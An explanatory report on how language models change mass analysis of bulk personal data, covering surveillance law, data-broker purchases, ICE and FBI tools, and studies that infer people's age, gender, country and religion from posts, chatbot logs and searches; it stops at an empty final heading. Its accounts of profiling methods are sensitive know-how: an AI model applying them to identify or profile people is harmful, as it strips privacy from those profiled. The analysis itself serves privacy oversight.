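# AI Analysis of Large Personal-Data Holdings: Judging and Limiting the Harm to Privacy and Democracy

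## Bulk personal data and what language models change

Governments and companies keep records of the phone locations, emails, purchases, photographs, search histories and border crossings of very large numbers of people. Such a store is a bulk holding when most of the people in it are not suspected of anything. Similarly, under the part of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 headed *Bulk personal dataset warrants*, an intelligence service has a bulk personal dataset if it keeps a set of personal data electronically for analysis and most of the people in the set "are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest" to it.

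The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a study that the US Director of National Intelligence requested after Edward Snowden's leaks, treats collection as bulk when a significant portion of the data does not concern current targets, regardless of how much data is collected. Under this definition, saving the email of everyone who uses a large provider is bulk collection, while saving every email to or from one arrested terrorist's address is targeted, however many emails he wrote. The committee admitted that "significant" is imprecise and that there is no bright line between bulk and targeted collection. It still preferred its definition to the White House's, which counted collection with any selection term as targeted, even a term as broad as "Syria".

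A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and often images. It can read, summarise and reason about material that nobody has sorted into tables. Mass analysis is automated analysis of all or most of a bulk holding, rather than only the records of chosen suspects. Agencies did this long before language models existed, so anyone judging a new programme needs to know which parts of it are new.

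### Collection, storage, searching and inference

Four things can happen to personal data in a bulk holding. An organisation collects it, stores it, searches it, and draws inferences from it.

The meaning of "collection" is contested. The National Research Council counts data as collected only once the government stores it, because many people's messages share the same cable and software has to examine all of them to discard most of them. It also records a rival view, that the intrusion happens when the data is captured, whatever happens afterwards. Once data is stored, the next question is how long agencies will keep it. Under US rules for foreign intelligence, the presumption is that agencies will delete most of the information they pick up about Americans after five years, with exceptions, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Searching means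 retrieving the stored records that match a query. When the National Security Agency (NSA) held Americans' phone records in bulk, an analyst could query a number only on a reasonable suspicion that it was tied to a foreign terrorist organisation. Inference means using the records to work out a fact that none of them states.

Most privacy rules govern collection, storage and searching. The US Privacy Act, for example, is built around searching. It applies to records that a federal agency retrieves by a person's name or identifying number, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explained in *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2017). That test is a poor fit for an analysis that processes every record without looking anyone up by name.

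Inference is less regulated. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) describes an "accuracy trap" in which people have a right to correct facts held about them but no right to challenge what someone concludes from those facts. A lender might infer an illness from an accurate list of purchases and refuse a loan, and the applicant would have nothing to correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, argues that an inference is itself personal data under the European Union's and India's data protection laws, so duties apply to it. But it acknowledges that those duties assume an inference explicit enough to be found. If a model makes an inference in an intermediate step and nobody records it, a regulator has little to inspect.

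### Terms that recur

Metadata is data about a communication or a device, such as who was involved, when and where. For a phone call, the two numbers, the time and the duration are metadata, and what was said is content. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, illustrates the difference with a private detective. A detective hired to spy bugs a house and reports the conversations, while one hired for surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought.

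Metadata can look harmless and is often ambiguous. The National Research Council illustrated this with a few invented call records. In one pair, someone receives a call and, 19 seconds after hanging up, calls a third number, which might mean that they are relaying a message. Another call was probably a pizza order, since the directory lists the number as a pizza shop. Millions of such records together are less ambiguous, even without the content of the calls. Schneier gives the example of searching for pairs of phones that approach each other, switch off, and switch on again an hour later while moving apart, a sign of a secret meeting.

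Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person that the records do not state, for instance that a writer is in her twenties from messages that never mention her age. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes this from aggregation, which gathers scattered facts that are already public. The two need different remedies because a person can sometimes take down a published fact, but it is much harder to stop leaving the clues from which a model infers an unpublished one.

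Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. For example, someone might use the job history in an "anonymous" interview to recognise which employee gave it.

Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Suppose a set of records contains 100 nurses, and a tool searching for them flags 50 people, of whom 40 are nurses. Its precision is 80 percent, and its recall is 40 percent because it missed 60 nurses. A vendor can mislead by quoting only one of these figures, so a buyer should ask for both.

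### Analysis before language models

Older analysis joined records that shared an identifier. In counterterrorism work, an analyst generally began with a "seed", such as a phone number found on a suspect, and searched the database for numbers that had been in contact with it, then for numbers that had been in contact with those. The National Research Council calls this contact chaining. The method needs a starting point and follows links already in the data.

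FALCON, a system at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, applied the same logic to many datasets at once. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Search & Analysis System* (2012), it copied in records from other government systems and indexed every word and string of numbers in them, with a pointer to the record where each occurred. If the same phone number turned up in two unconnected investigations, the index could link them. The software then charted the links between people and organisations, or arranged events by time or place.

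People did much of the sorting. ICE staff uploaded seized or subpoenaed records by hand, typed in details such as a known alias, and labelled each upload with a category that determined how long the system would keep it. A supervisor had to approve each of these uploads. Access limits and audit logs covered the searches. FALCON's safeguards therefore mainly controlled what data went in, how long it stayed and who looked at it. The closest thing to a control on inference was the rule that a supervisor had to approve a chart before it left the system.

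Mass analysis of personal data was possible well before language models arrived. By joining up enough data, analysts could produce a "pattern of life", meaning a person's daily routine, contacts and recurring movements. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts that intelligence agencies were then doing this with platforms such as Gotham, made by the US company Palantir. British intelligence services had already noted in their *Handling arrangements* that bulk datasets are typically too large to process manually.

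The older tools handled prose badly. FALCON could find a word inside a free-text field but could not interpret the sentence. ICE tried to fix this with a later platform, and DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment* (2020) describes how much work it took. Before one tool could learn to extract names, phone numbers and relationships from investigators' reports, staff had to mark examples by hand. They set aside some of the marked records as a test and retrained the tool until its answers matched. ICE left the question of using it on other kinds of records, such as arrest files, for later.

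### What language models add

Language models read unstructured material without that preparation. In its 2025 inventory of AI uses, DHS listed *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, which extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, which summarises tips from the public. FedScoop, a trade publication, reported that both tools use Palantir technology and that the tip tool runs on commercially available models with no training on agency data. Five years earlier the same agency had been marking up records by hand. Both entries describe extraction and summary, which are far from judging what people believe but rely on the same ability to read. That ability extends to pictures. Mireshghallah and Li describe models that infer a precise location from a photograph with no obvious clues to where it was taken.

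Models can also search by meaning, whereas an index matches exact words. Schneier points out that keyword censorship, as practised in China, is crude and easy to get around. Changing the vocabulary helps much less against a model. Just Security notes that a model asked who is organising a protest can find a person whose own messages never use the word "protest", without an analyst entering that person's name or email address. In US foreign intelligence databases, the restrictions on retrieving an American's communications apply when an analyst types in a search term for that American, and the system logs the term. With an open question, there may be no such term to log.

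Analysts using contact chaining started with a person and looked for that person's connections. With a language model, according to Just Security, they can also start with a characteristic and ask for everyone who has it. Its examples include asking who holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Either side of politics can use this technique equally well.

Analysis with models also needs far fewer people. During the Vietnam War, the US Army's domestic intelligence programme used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or roughly 67 files per agent. The agents also infiltrated groups, so the ratio is only a rough guide. People had to do the reading and listening, and Schneier argues that this need for human labour has always limited spying on whole populations, even after phones and payment cards made it cheap to track where people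 go. Models remove much of that limit, since an agency can run as many copies as it can pay for. They also remove an unplanned safeguard, because the people a large programme employs might object to it or talk about it.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) warns against the belief that a model can infer "everything from everything". It notes that such inferences are mostly actuarial, meaning that they rest on correlations across many people that may not hold for the person in question. The warning is fair, and it weakens the claim that privacy is already lost. But because these correlations do not hold for everyone, an agency acting on the inferences will act on some that are wrong.

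### A hypothetical city programme

In a hypothetical case, a city agency buys a month of location records for 1 million phones, links them to public social media posts, and asks a language model who is likely to organise a protest.

Each step looks ordinary on its own. The agency bought the location data on the open market, and US agencies hold that they need no warrant to buy such data, even where they would need one to compel a phone company to hand over similar records. The posts were public, and no officer searched for anyone by name. But the location records are metadata tied to phones, so joining them to posts requires re-identification, and probably no record states that a person is "likely to organise a protest". Whatever the programme reveals about a named person is created at the inference step, where the rules are weakest.

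Parts of this already exist. In August 2026 WIRED reported on OS Investigate, a police tool from Flock Safety, a US company that sells licence-plate cameras. According to The Next Web's summary of the investigation, *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, police can describe a pattern of movement in a given area and period and get a list of matching people or vehicles. Fourteen of the prompts WIRED examined need no plate, name or physical description. The tool can then attach names, addresses and relatives to a plate. Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described, but said it was still developing the tool with a small group of police partners and that its features might change. The hypothetical city differs mainly in that its questions are about politics.

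Several people might have to judge the city's plan at different times. The city's privacy officer would ideally see it before the purchase. Council members and their advisers would see it when the agency asks for money. A regulator or judge would probably see it only after a complaint. The policy staff of the company that supplies the model might also have to decide whether its terms allow the use.

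All of them should establish the facts before turning to the law. They need to know what the location records contain and how the seller obtained them, what a model can infer from a month of movements and a set of posts, and whether anyone can reliably link the phones to people. If nobody can, the list is useless and the plan fails before any legal argument starts. They should then consider the cost, because a cheap programme is easy to repeat, and the error rate, because it determines who gets hurt. An inaccurate list puts people under suspicion who never planned anything, but an accurate one may do more damage to political life because officials can use it to identify the real organisers.

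Once the harms are identified, a lawyer can usefully assess whether the programme is lawful, because many legal tests depend on how intrusive a measure is and what it achieves. The choice of limits comes last because it depends on the earlier answers. Better testing and human review might fix a programme whose only fault is error, but they would not address a council's objection to the city having such a list at all.

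## Finding out what data is held and how it was obtained

The privacy officer in the hypothetical city would start with an inventory. It should list every set of personal records the programme will use, what each contains, how many people it covers, who can search it and how the agency got it. The last item matters because it determines what documentation exists. A court order leaves a file with a judge and a purchase leaves an invoice, but interception abroad may leave nothing that an outsider will ever see.

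Most large holdings come from companies' records on their own users, purchases from data brokers, court orders, foreign intelligence collection, or the merging of government files.

### Records that companies hold on their own users

Email providers hold the full text of their users' messages, often going back many years. Cloud services hold photographs, often with the time and place each was taken. Search engines hold queries, and chatbot companies hold conversations in which people explain medical or legal problems in detail. The largest services each have more than a billion users. They mostly publish counts of users and government requests, so outsiders cannot tell how much data an average account contains.

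The company decides who can read user content, subject to the law. An inventory therefore has to list the employees, contractors, automated systems and outside firms that can read it.

AT&T and Verizon show why the question about outside firms matters. A phone network has to know roughly where each phone is in order to connect calls. The two carriers sold access to that information without telling their customers, so anyone relying on what customers were told would not have learned about the buyers. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court sided 8 to 1 with the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine them, according to a post among Techdirt's *location data* stories.

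### The data broker market

Location data often comes from an app that has a good reason to ask where the phone is, such as a weather or prayer-time app. The developer may then sell the readings. Advertising is another source. An app with space for an advert typically sends details of the phone, sometimes including its position, to many companies that bid for the space. A bidder can keep those details even if it loses. Brokers combine records from many apps and usually sell them under an advertising identifier, a string of characters assigned to the phone and used in place of a name.

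Anyone who can pay may be able to see this kind of data. In October 2025, a speaker in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 119-259* warned that foreign intelligence services can harvest it, and that combining seemingly insignificant details can reveal troop movements.

The US military also buys commercial data. Just Security cites a 2020 report by the news site Motherboard that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. That figure indicates how large a population one purchase can reach, but not how many people the military tracked, since many downloads are inactive and most were probably outside the United States. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases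 includes the contents of communications. The Defense Department acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much.

The evidence on the FBI is narrower than many headlines suggested. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then its director, told the Senate that to his knowledge the bureau was not currently buying location data derived from internet advertising. On 18 March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, whether that was still the case and whether he would commit to not buying Americans' location data. CNN's transcript, *U.S. Senate Intel Committee Hearing on "Worldwide Threats"* (2026), records Patel answering, "We do purchase commercially available information". He said the purchases were lawful and had produced valuable intelligence.

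Wyden took this as an admission about location data. But Patel had not used the word "location", and the FBI later said so in a statement that FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* reported. The word "Resumes" in that headline is also poorly supported, because Wray's denial covered only one kind of data and the bureau may have been buying other kinds all along. An inventory should list the FBI's purchases of commercial data as confirmed and its purchases of location data as unconfirmed, while noting that Patel had a direct chance to rule out the latter and did not.

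Wyden then turned to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which he said had confirmed in 2021 that it had bought and searched domestic location data. The agency's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, replied that its purchases complied with the law. He did not say whether the agency still buys location data.

The record is clearer for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). For *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, Cox (2026) obtained an internal DHS document showing that CBP had used location data from the advertising industry to track phones.

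Official reporting on data purchases has only just begun. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies buy, with some statistics on sensitive data and spending. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that this has widened the transparency gap between the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, and that law enforcement should have to make similar disclosures.

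### Records obtained by court order

A court order lets an agency demand records from the company that holds them. A judge sees the application, and the government publishes totals for national security cases. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), surveillance and search orders that require probable cause had an estimated 606 targets in 2025. Of these, 49 were "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and some American organisations.

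Orders for business records reach much further. In 2025, agencies used them to collect information involving 268,369 unique identifiers, up from 63,260 the year before. One person can have several identifiers, so this is not a count of people. Even so, the number of targets is a poor guide to how many people's details an agency receives. These totals exclude ordinary criminal investigations.

In a "tower dump", investigators demand the records of every phone that connected to a particular mast during a set period. In early 2025 a magistrate judge in Mississippi rejected four FBI applications for such warrants, and a second federal judge has since upheld the refusal, according to an August 2026 post in Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* stories. The warrants would have given the FBI records on everyone near those masts, most of them bystanders. When an agency obtains a dump, the inventory should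 record what happened to the bystanders' records after the case closed.

### Foreign intelligence collection

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect the communications of foreigners outside the country without individual warrants. The government chooses a target and collects communications from the phone numbers, email addresses or other "selectors" that the target uses. The collected data includes the content of messages and calls as well as metadata.

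ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023, a rise of 30 percent in two years. A target can be an individual or a group. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target unless the agencies know that several belong to the same user, so the number of distinct people and groups may be lower.

The raw data goes to the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, and each may search only its own copy. The FBI's copy covers about 3 percent of the targets, or roughly 10,600. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

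ODNI says that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, because officials must justify each target individually. That makes it targeted collection under the National Research Council's definition. The resulting database could still be a bulk holding if most of the people in it are there only because they wrote to or phoned a target. Nobody outside the agencies can check this, because the total number of people in the database is not public.

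Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs intelligence work, permits bulk collection overseas. No court supervises that collection, and ODNI's yearly statistics do not cover it. According to Just Security, the NSA recorded the content of virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas under a programme codenamed SOMALGET, and kept each recording for 30 days. The recordings would have included calls by the many American tourists who visit the islands. This information comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked more than a decade ago, so it cannot establish what the NSA records today.

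Just Security considers it almost certain that collection under the order far exceeds collection under Section 702. This is a reasonable inference, since the order permits bulk collection and Section 702 does not, but there are no published totals to compare. The official statistics therefore give a detailed picture only of what is probably the smaller programme.

### Merged government files

Governments also acquire new holdings by joining files they already have. Tax offices have records of incomes and home addresses, and benefit agencies have records of illness, disability and family members. Each office uses its file for its own work, but an agency that joins the files can answer questions that no single office could.

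*Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026) describes how, since 2025, DHS has paid Palantir to build "dashboards" on individuals, which ICE agents open through apps. The dashboards draw on sources such as the tax service (the IRS) and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The paper also describes a wider data-sharing network that has supported hundreds of thousands of bulk searches of driver's licence and vehicle data and has recently expanded to voter registration and Social Security records.

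Her policy brief is a student's work and relies largely on press reports. For the tax records, she cites a July 2025 ProPublica article. According to its headline, the IRS "is building" a system to share millions of taxpayers' data with ICE. That is evidence of a plan under way, so an inventory should not record it as a finished transfer. The brief also wrongly describes Section 702 as meant to prevent bulk collection on citizens. Its account of the merged files is a good list of what to request from DHS, but an adviser should see the agreements between the agencies before relying on any item.

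Merging also loses information that an inventory needs. A patient might give Medicaid her address so that her insurer can write to her. In a merged file the address looks like any other, and an agent reading it may not know why or when she gave it, or what the government promised about its use. ICE's older FALCON system at least made staff label each upload. Each item in a merged file needs a similar label recording its source, date and original purpose.

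### ICE's tools as several routes combined

Gibbons-Shapiro describes ICE using the following tools.

| Tool | What it gives ICE | How the data is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's ELITE | Addresses, criminal records and a "confidence score" | Merged files, among other sources |
| Penlink | Social media and other web data, and the location of phones | Purchase and scraping of websites |
| Flock Safety | Sightings of licence plates from a network of nearly 80,000 cameras | A company's own holdings, through a contract or through local police |
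| Mobile Fortify | The identity of a person whose face an agent scans | ICE's own collection, matched against a database |
| Paragon | The contents of a phone, including encrypted chats | Remote hacking |

The confidence score rates how recent and accurate a person's details are likely to be. It does not measure whether ICE is right to pursue the person, though it is easy to misread that way. ICE also pays private investigators to verify the details, so people outside the government see some of them.

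Face scans and hacking do not fit any of the five routes, because the agency collects the data itself. An inventory that covers only data obtained from others would miss both.

A list of contracts may not show who has access to the data, as happened with Flock's cameras. Local police were searching Flock's database for "illegal immigration" before ICE had any official contract with the company. In 2025, the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had illegally given CBP access to the state's cameras, and ordered the company to stop. It is better to ask who can run a search, and to check the answer against the log of searches.

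Techdirt's *locate x* stories include a July 2026 account of a leaked ICE document, obtained by the news site 404 Media, that lists the tools officials can use. Officials across the agency have access to smartphone location data, facial recognition apps, and tools for approaching people online under a false identity. This access is weak evidence of how often officials use the tools, but an officer who has it can start without a new purchase or approval.

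### Which holdings language models now read

The clearest public evidence is DHS's 2025 inventory of AI uses, which lists two ICE tools, one that processes tips and one that extracts addresses (apparently ELITE). Civilian agencies publish such inventories, but national security systems are exempt, so the public knows more about immigration enforcement than about the NSA.

The documents show that the military has AI models on its classified systems, but not what data it uses them on. The Pentagon had already run Anthropic's language model Claude on classified systems in a pilot, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. Just Security argues from this that models could analyse the location and internet records that the military buys. The argument is sound as a warning, since the same department now has both the data and the models.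 But it is based on what models can do, and Just Security identifies no case of the Pentagon using one on bought records.

The position is similar for the FBI. When Wyden objected to Patel's answer, he said that buying such data was especially dangerous given the use of AI to comb through it. Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI is Buying Private Data on Americans* read this as a hint that the FBI might be feeding its purchases to AI, noting that Wyden often raises classified matters he cannot discuss openly. This reading is plausible because Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but Patel did not mention AI, and a senator's hint does not confirm that the FBI is using it on the data.

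Just Security notes that if the court supervising the Section 702 programme has examined the use of AI on its data, that analysis remains classified. A legislator with the right clearance could ask to see it. Anyone else should list the use of AI on Section 702 data as unknown, not as absent.

A request for an inventory should ask which models the agency uses, by name and version, which databases each model can read, and whether the agency keeps the model's queries and answers. If the request only asks "Does the agency use AI?", the agency can easily give a truthful answer that reveals nothing useful.

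### How an inventory goes wrong

An inventory can miss data that agencies buy because they do not call the purchases surveillance. Just Security explains that the government uses the word only for data it compels someone to hand over, so the Pentagon can buy records of Americans' movements and still say that it conducts no mass domestic surveillance. An official may therefore sincerely answer "no" to a question about surveillance even if the agency buys such records.

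Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, defended the purchases at the March hearing. He argued that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it too when it helps to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared this to the police searching rubbish left on the kerb. His argument concerns whether the FBI may buy the data, and gives no reason to leave the purchase off a list. If the data really is as ordinary as kerbside rubbish, listing it should do the bureau little harm.

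Even when agencies report purchases, their definitions affect the totals. A 2024 policy framework for intelligence agencies gives extra protection to "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information, so two agencies could classify the same file differently. The completeness of ODNI's new statistics on sensitive purchases depends on those decisions.

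Incidental collection is missing because the government has never published a count of the Americans whose communications it gathers under Section 702. ODNI does count the search terms that concern US persons. In the latest reporting year the FBI used 7,413 of them and the other three agencies 7,724. Neither figure includes people whose messages are in the database but have not been searched. The figures also count distinct terms, so an analyst who searches for the same email address fifty times adds one to the total. Open-ended questions put to an AI model may add nothing to either total.

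The number of targets is not enough to estimate how many Americans are in the database. Suppose that one target in ten was in touch with five Americans, and that no American was in touch with two targets. The 2025 database would then include about 175,000 Americans. If every target was in touch with five, it would include about 1.75 million. Both contact rates are invented, and the official figures give no reason to prefer either.

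The agencies say that counting the Americans affected is impractical and could itself invade privacy, since an analyst might have to investigate people of no intelligence interest to find out which of them are American. Sharon Bradford Franklin, then chair of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government's watchdog for these programmes, told Congress that a calculation "would not be feasible", according to Reason's *We Still Don't Know the Full Extent of the Government's Warrantless Electronic*. In the same testimony, she said the number matters because more safeguards are needed if more Americans are affected.

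Elisebeth Collins, an earlier member of the board, was less pessimistic. POGO's *One Huge Unanswered Question in Key Surveillance Debate* reports that she sympathised with the NSA's privacy argument but still wanted an estimate, and thought one more feasible for phone calls than for internet traffic. A phone number generally indicates its country, whereas an email address often does not, so the NSA could estimate the American share of calls from the numbers without anyone listening to the calls. The estimate would be rough and would miss Americans using foreign phones, but it would show whether tens of thousands of people or millions were involved.

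The third gap is data without names. A broker can describe a file of advertising identifiers and coordinates as anonymous, and a register of personal data may then omit it. The Privacy Act's retrieval test makes this omission easier, as does the 2024 framework's "substantial volume" test, which is based on personally identifiable information. The framework also has a test for data that establishes a pattern of life, but again each agency decides when a file meets it.

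In the hypothetical city, the agency is buying a month of movements for 1 million phones, and the seller has supplied no names. If the privacy officer accepts that the records are anonymous, the inventory will omit the phone records, the most important entry, and contain only public social media posts. The programme will then appear to read only what people chose to publish. The officer should list the phone records as personal data unless a test shows that nobody can trace them to the phones' owners.

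## Testing what a model can infer from messages, searches and photos

The inventory shows the privacy officer what the city's records state. To judge the programme, the officer also needs to know what a model could infer from them and how often it would be wrong. Researchers have tested this on public posts, chatbot conversations, search histories, photographs and the adverts that people see. Models can infer facts that nobody stated, but their accuracy varies widely by attribute, and several high scores look less impressive when compared with a simple guess.

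### From a short message to a ranked guess

An invented message might read, "Last of my three long days tomorrow, then home. Mum has the little one till Thursday. Metro's off at the coast again so it's the bus for me. Knackered."

The writer gives no name, age, job or town, but the message contains some unusual details that a model can interpret using its own knowledge. British nurses call a twelve-hour shift a "long day", and "knackered" is British slang for exhausted. Newcastle's Metro runs to the coast, while Britain's other Metro, in the West Midlands, is far inland.

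The model then ranks the possible answers. For location, it puts the Newcastle area first, far ahead of the rest of Britain. For occupation, it might rank nurse first, then healthcare assistant, then care-home worker. A small child, and a grandmother who can look after the child for days, suggest an age between 25 and 34, or less probably between 35 and 44. The model could update these rankings with more messages. If the writer later mentioned revising for finals, for example, a student nurse would become more likely and the age estimate would fall.

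A model asked for the writer's sex would probably answer "female", because most nurses are women. The message doesn't include the writer's sex, and the model would wrongly give the same answer if a male nurse had written it.

### Public posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this ability. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 read a comment about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The researchers collected 520 profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under invented names, and read them to record eight attributes such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched their reading 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95 percent. It was best on sex (98 percent) and worst on income (about 63 percent).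 The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

The researchers had no questionnaire from the Reddit users, so the 85 percent figure measures the model's agreement with careful readers, who could themselves be wrong. It also covers only the cases where those readers were reasonably sure of an answer. That was true for 1,066 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each of 520 people), or about a quarter. The study therefore does not show that a model can fill in 85 percent of a stranger's profile.

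Staab and colleagues also ran the posts through commercial software that removes names, places, dates and ages. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent. Across attributes, its accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent where a person had more or less stated the attribute, but only from 69 to 62 percent where the human readers had found the inference hardest. Removing identifying words is therefore a weak protection against the inferences that people are least likely to realize their posts allow.

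Later systems use AI agents, which work through a long history in many steps and can look for any personal fact instead of a fixed list. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built one that produced an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, including health conditions and relationships. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these inferences and accepted nearly all of them. But again they had no known answers for the Reddit users and could only judge whether an inference seemed right from the posts, so a plausible mistake would probably have passed. The study is therefore better evidence of how many attributes an agent will produce than of how accurate they are.

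*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had more reliable answers for age and sex against which to check the model's inferences. Its 208 Reddit users had given both in the short label that Reddit lets people display beside their names, and the researchers removed comments that stated either directly. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right about sex for 88.5 percent of users and about age for 80.8 percent, counting an age range as correct if it contained the real age. A simpler method, which gave the model a person's whole history at once, did better overall, so profiling people takes little engineering skill. The simpler method did fail for seven people whose histories were too long.

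Their system also recorded which comments led to each guess, typically about 3 percent of a person's comments. When the model saw only those comments, it was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when it saw the same number of random ones. A rule that limits an agency to keeping the "relevant" part of each person's history may therefore still let it keep nearly all of what makes the person easy to profile.

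### ChatGPT histories

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the published test closest to a real company's data holding. In February 2026, Zaman and Garimella paid online workers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They analysed 1,057 donors whose age, gender and country they already knew, so they could check the model's inferences against the real answers.

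The researchers first measured how much people disclose. A model classified 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about work, study, habits and moods. Half the donors had disclosed personal information within the first 14 percent of their history. The 34.5 percent may be too high, because the classifier was instructed to assume that a question concerned the user unless the message clearly showed otherwise. A parent asking about a child's rash could be counted as disclosing a rash of their own.

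The researchers then used Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to check every message for direct statements about the donor's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "as a single mother". They removed every message that contained one and had the same model guess each donor's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. Because one model did both jobs, the guesses could not draw on background information that was unavailable to the filter.

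The study reports its results as F1 scores. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, and ranges from 0 to 1. The nurse-finding tool, with precision of 0.8 and recall of 0.4, has an F1 of 0.64 divided by 1.2, or 0.53, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot score well by flagging only a few obvious cases. Where there were several possible answers, Zaman and Garimella calculated an F1 for each and averaged them, giving more weight to answers that applied to more donors.

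| Attribute | Language model | Conventional classifier | Always guessing the commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The model identified the right country for 81 percent of people, while answering "India" every time would have scored 43 percent. It got gender right for 76 percent, against 66 percent for always answering "man", and age group right for 52 percent, against 40 percent for always answering "25 to 34". The result for country is strong, but an official who acted on the gender guesses would be wrong for about one person in four.

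The conventional classifier used word frequencies, writing style and topics, and was nearly as accurate as the language model on age. However, it had to learn from other donors whose true age or gender the researchers knew. The language model needed no such examples, so an organisation could run it on a holding without first collecting that information. For age, where accuracy hardly improved, the main change is that more organisations can make the inference.

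Part of the country score may come from easy clues. Brazilian donors often wrote in Portuguese, which few people in the other three countries would do. Some donors may also have mentioned their own cities in messages that the model read, because the filter did not look for places. Zaman and Garimella describe software that detects place names and later write as if it had cleaned the text, but according to their methods section they used it only to count disclosures.

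After the first 5 percent of a history, the model's F1 was 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender. Only age took much longer. A company that deleted most of each user's old conversations would therefore do little to hide the user's country or gender.

The donors were younger, more at ease with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, which may have made their traits easier to infer. Stronger models than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, might do better, but the study did not test any. The averages also hide uneven errors, such as classifying half the women as men, which matter a great deal to anyone screening a whole population. The scores come from logs stripped of what users said about themselves. A company analysing its own logs would have no reason to remove those statements, so it could learn more.

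### Searches and videos from the same people

In a second test, 212 of the Indian donors also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. The same model profiled each person separately from each of the four sources. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source | Gender | Education | Religion | Monthly income | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
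| Google Search | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| YouTube searches | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Voting preference was harder to infer, and the best score, 0.52, came from ChatGPT. No source was best for every attribute. Religion was easy to infer from YouTube searches because people search for prayers and rituals there, while education was easier to infer from long conversations about study and work. Viewing history was the weakest source for most attributes, probably because people watch whatever comes up next and share devices with their families.

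The gender scores are less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 donors were men and answering "man" every time would score an F1 of about 0.74. The religion scores have a similar problem, and the study gives no guessing baseline for them. If 80 percent of the donors were Hindu, roughly the national share, always answering "Hindu" would score about 0.71, the same as the model's score from the ChatGPT histories. Only its score from the YouTube searches would then be clearly better than guessing.

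In an inventory, search queries should receive the same protection as chatbot conversations because they are about as revealing. The study did not test what a model could infer from all four sources at once. A company that runs a search engine, a video site and a chatbot could combine them, and the sources' different strengths suggest that the combination would reveal more than any one of them.

### What photographs reveal

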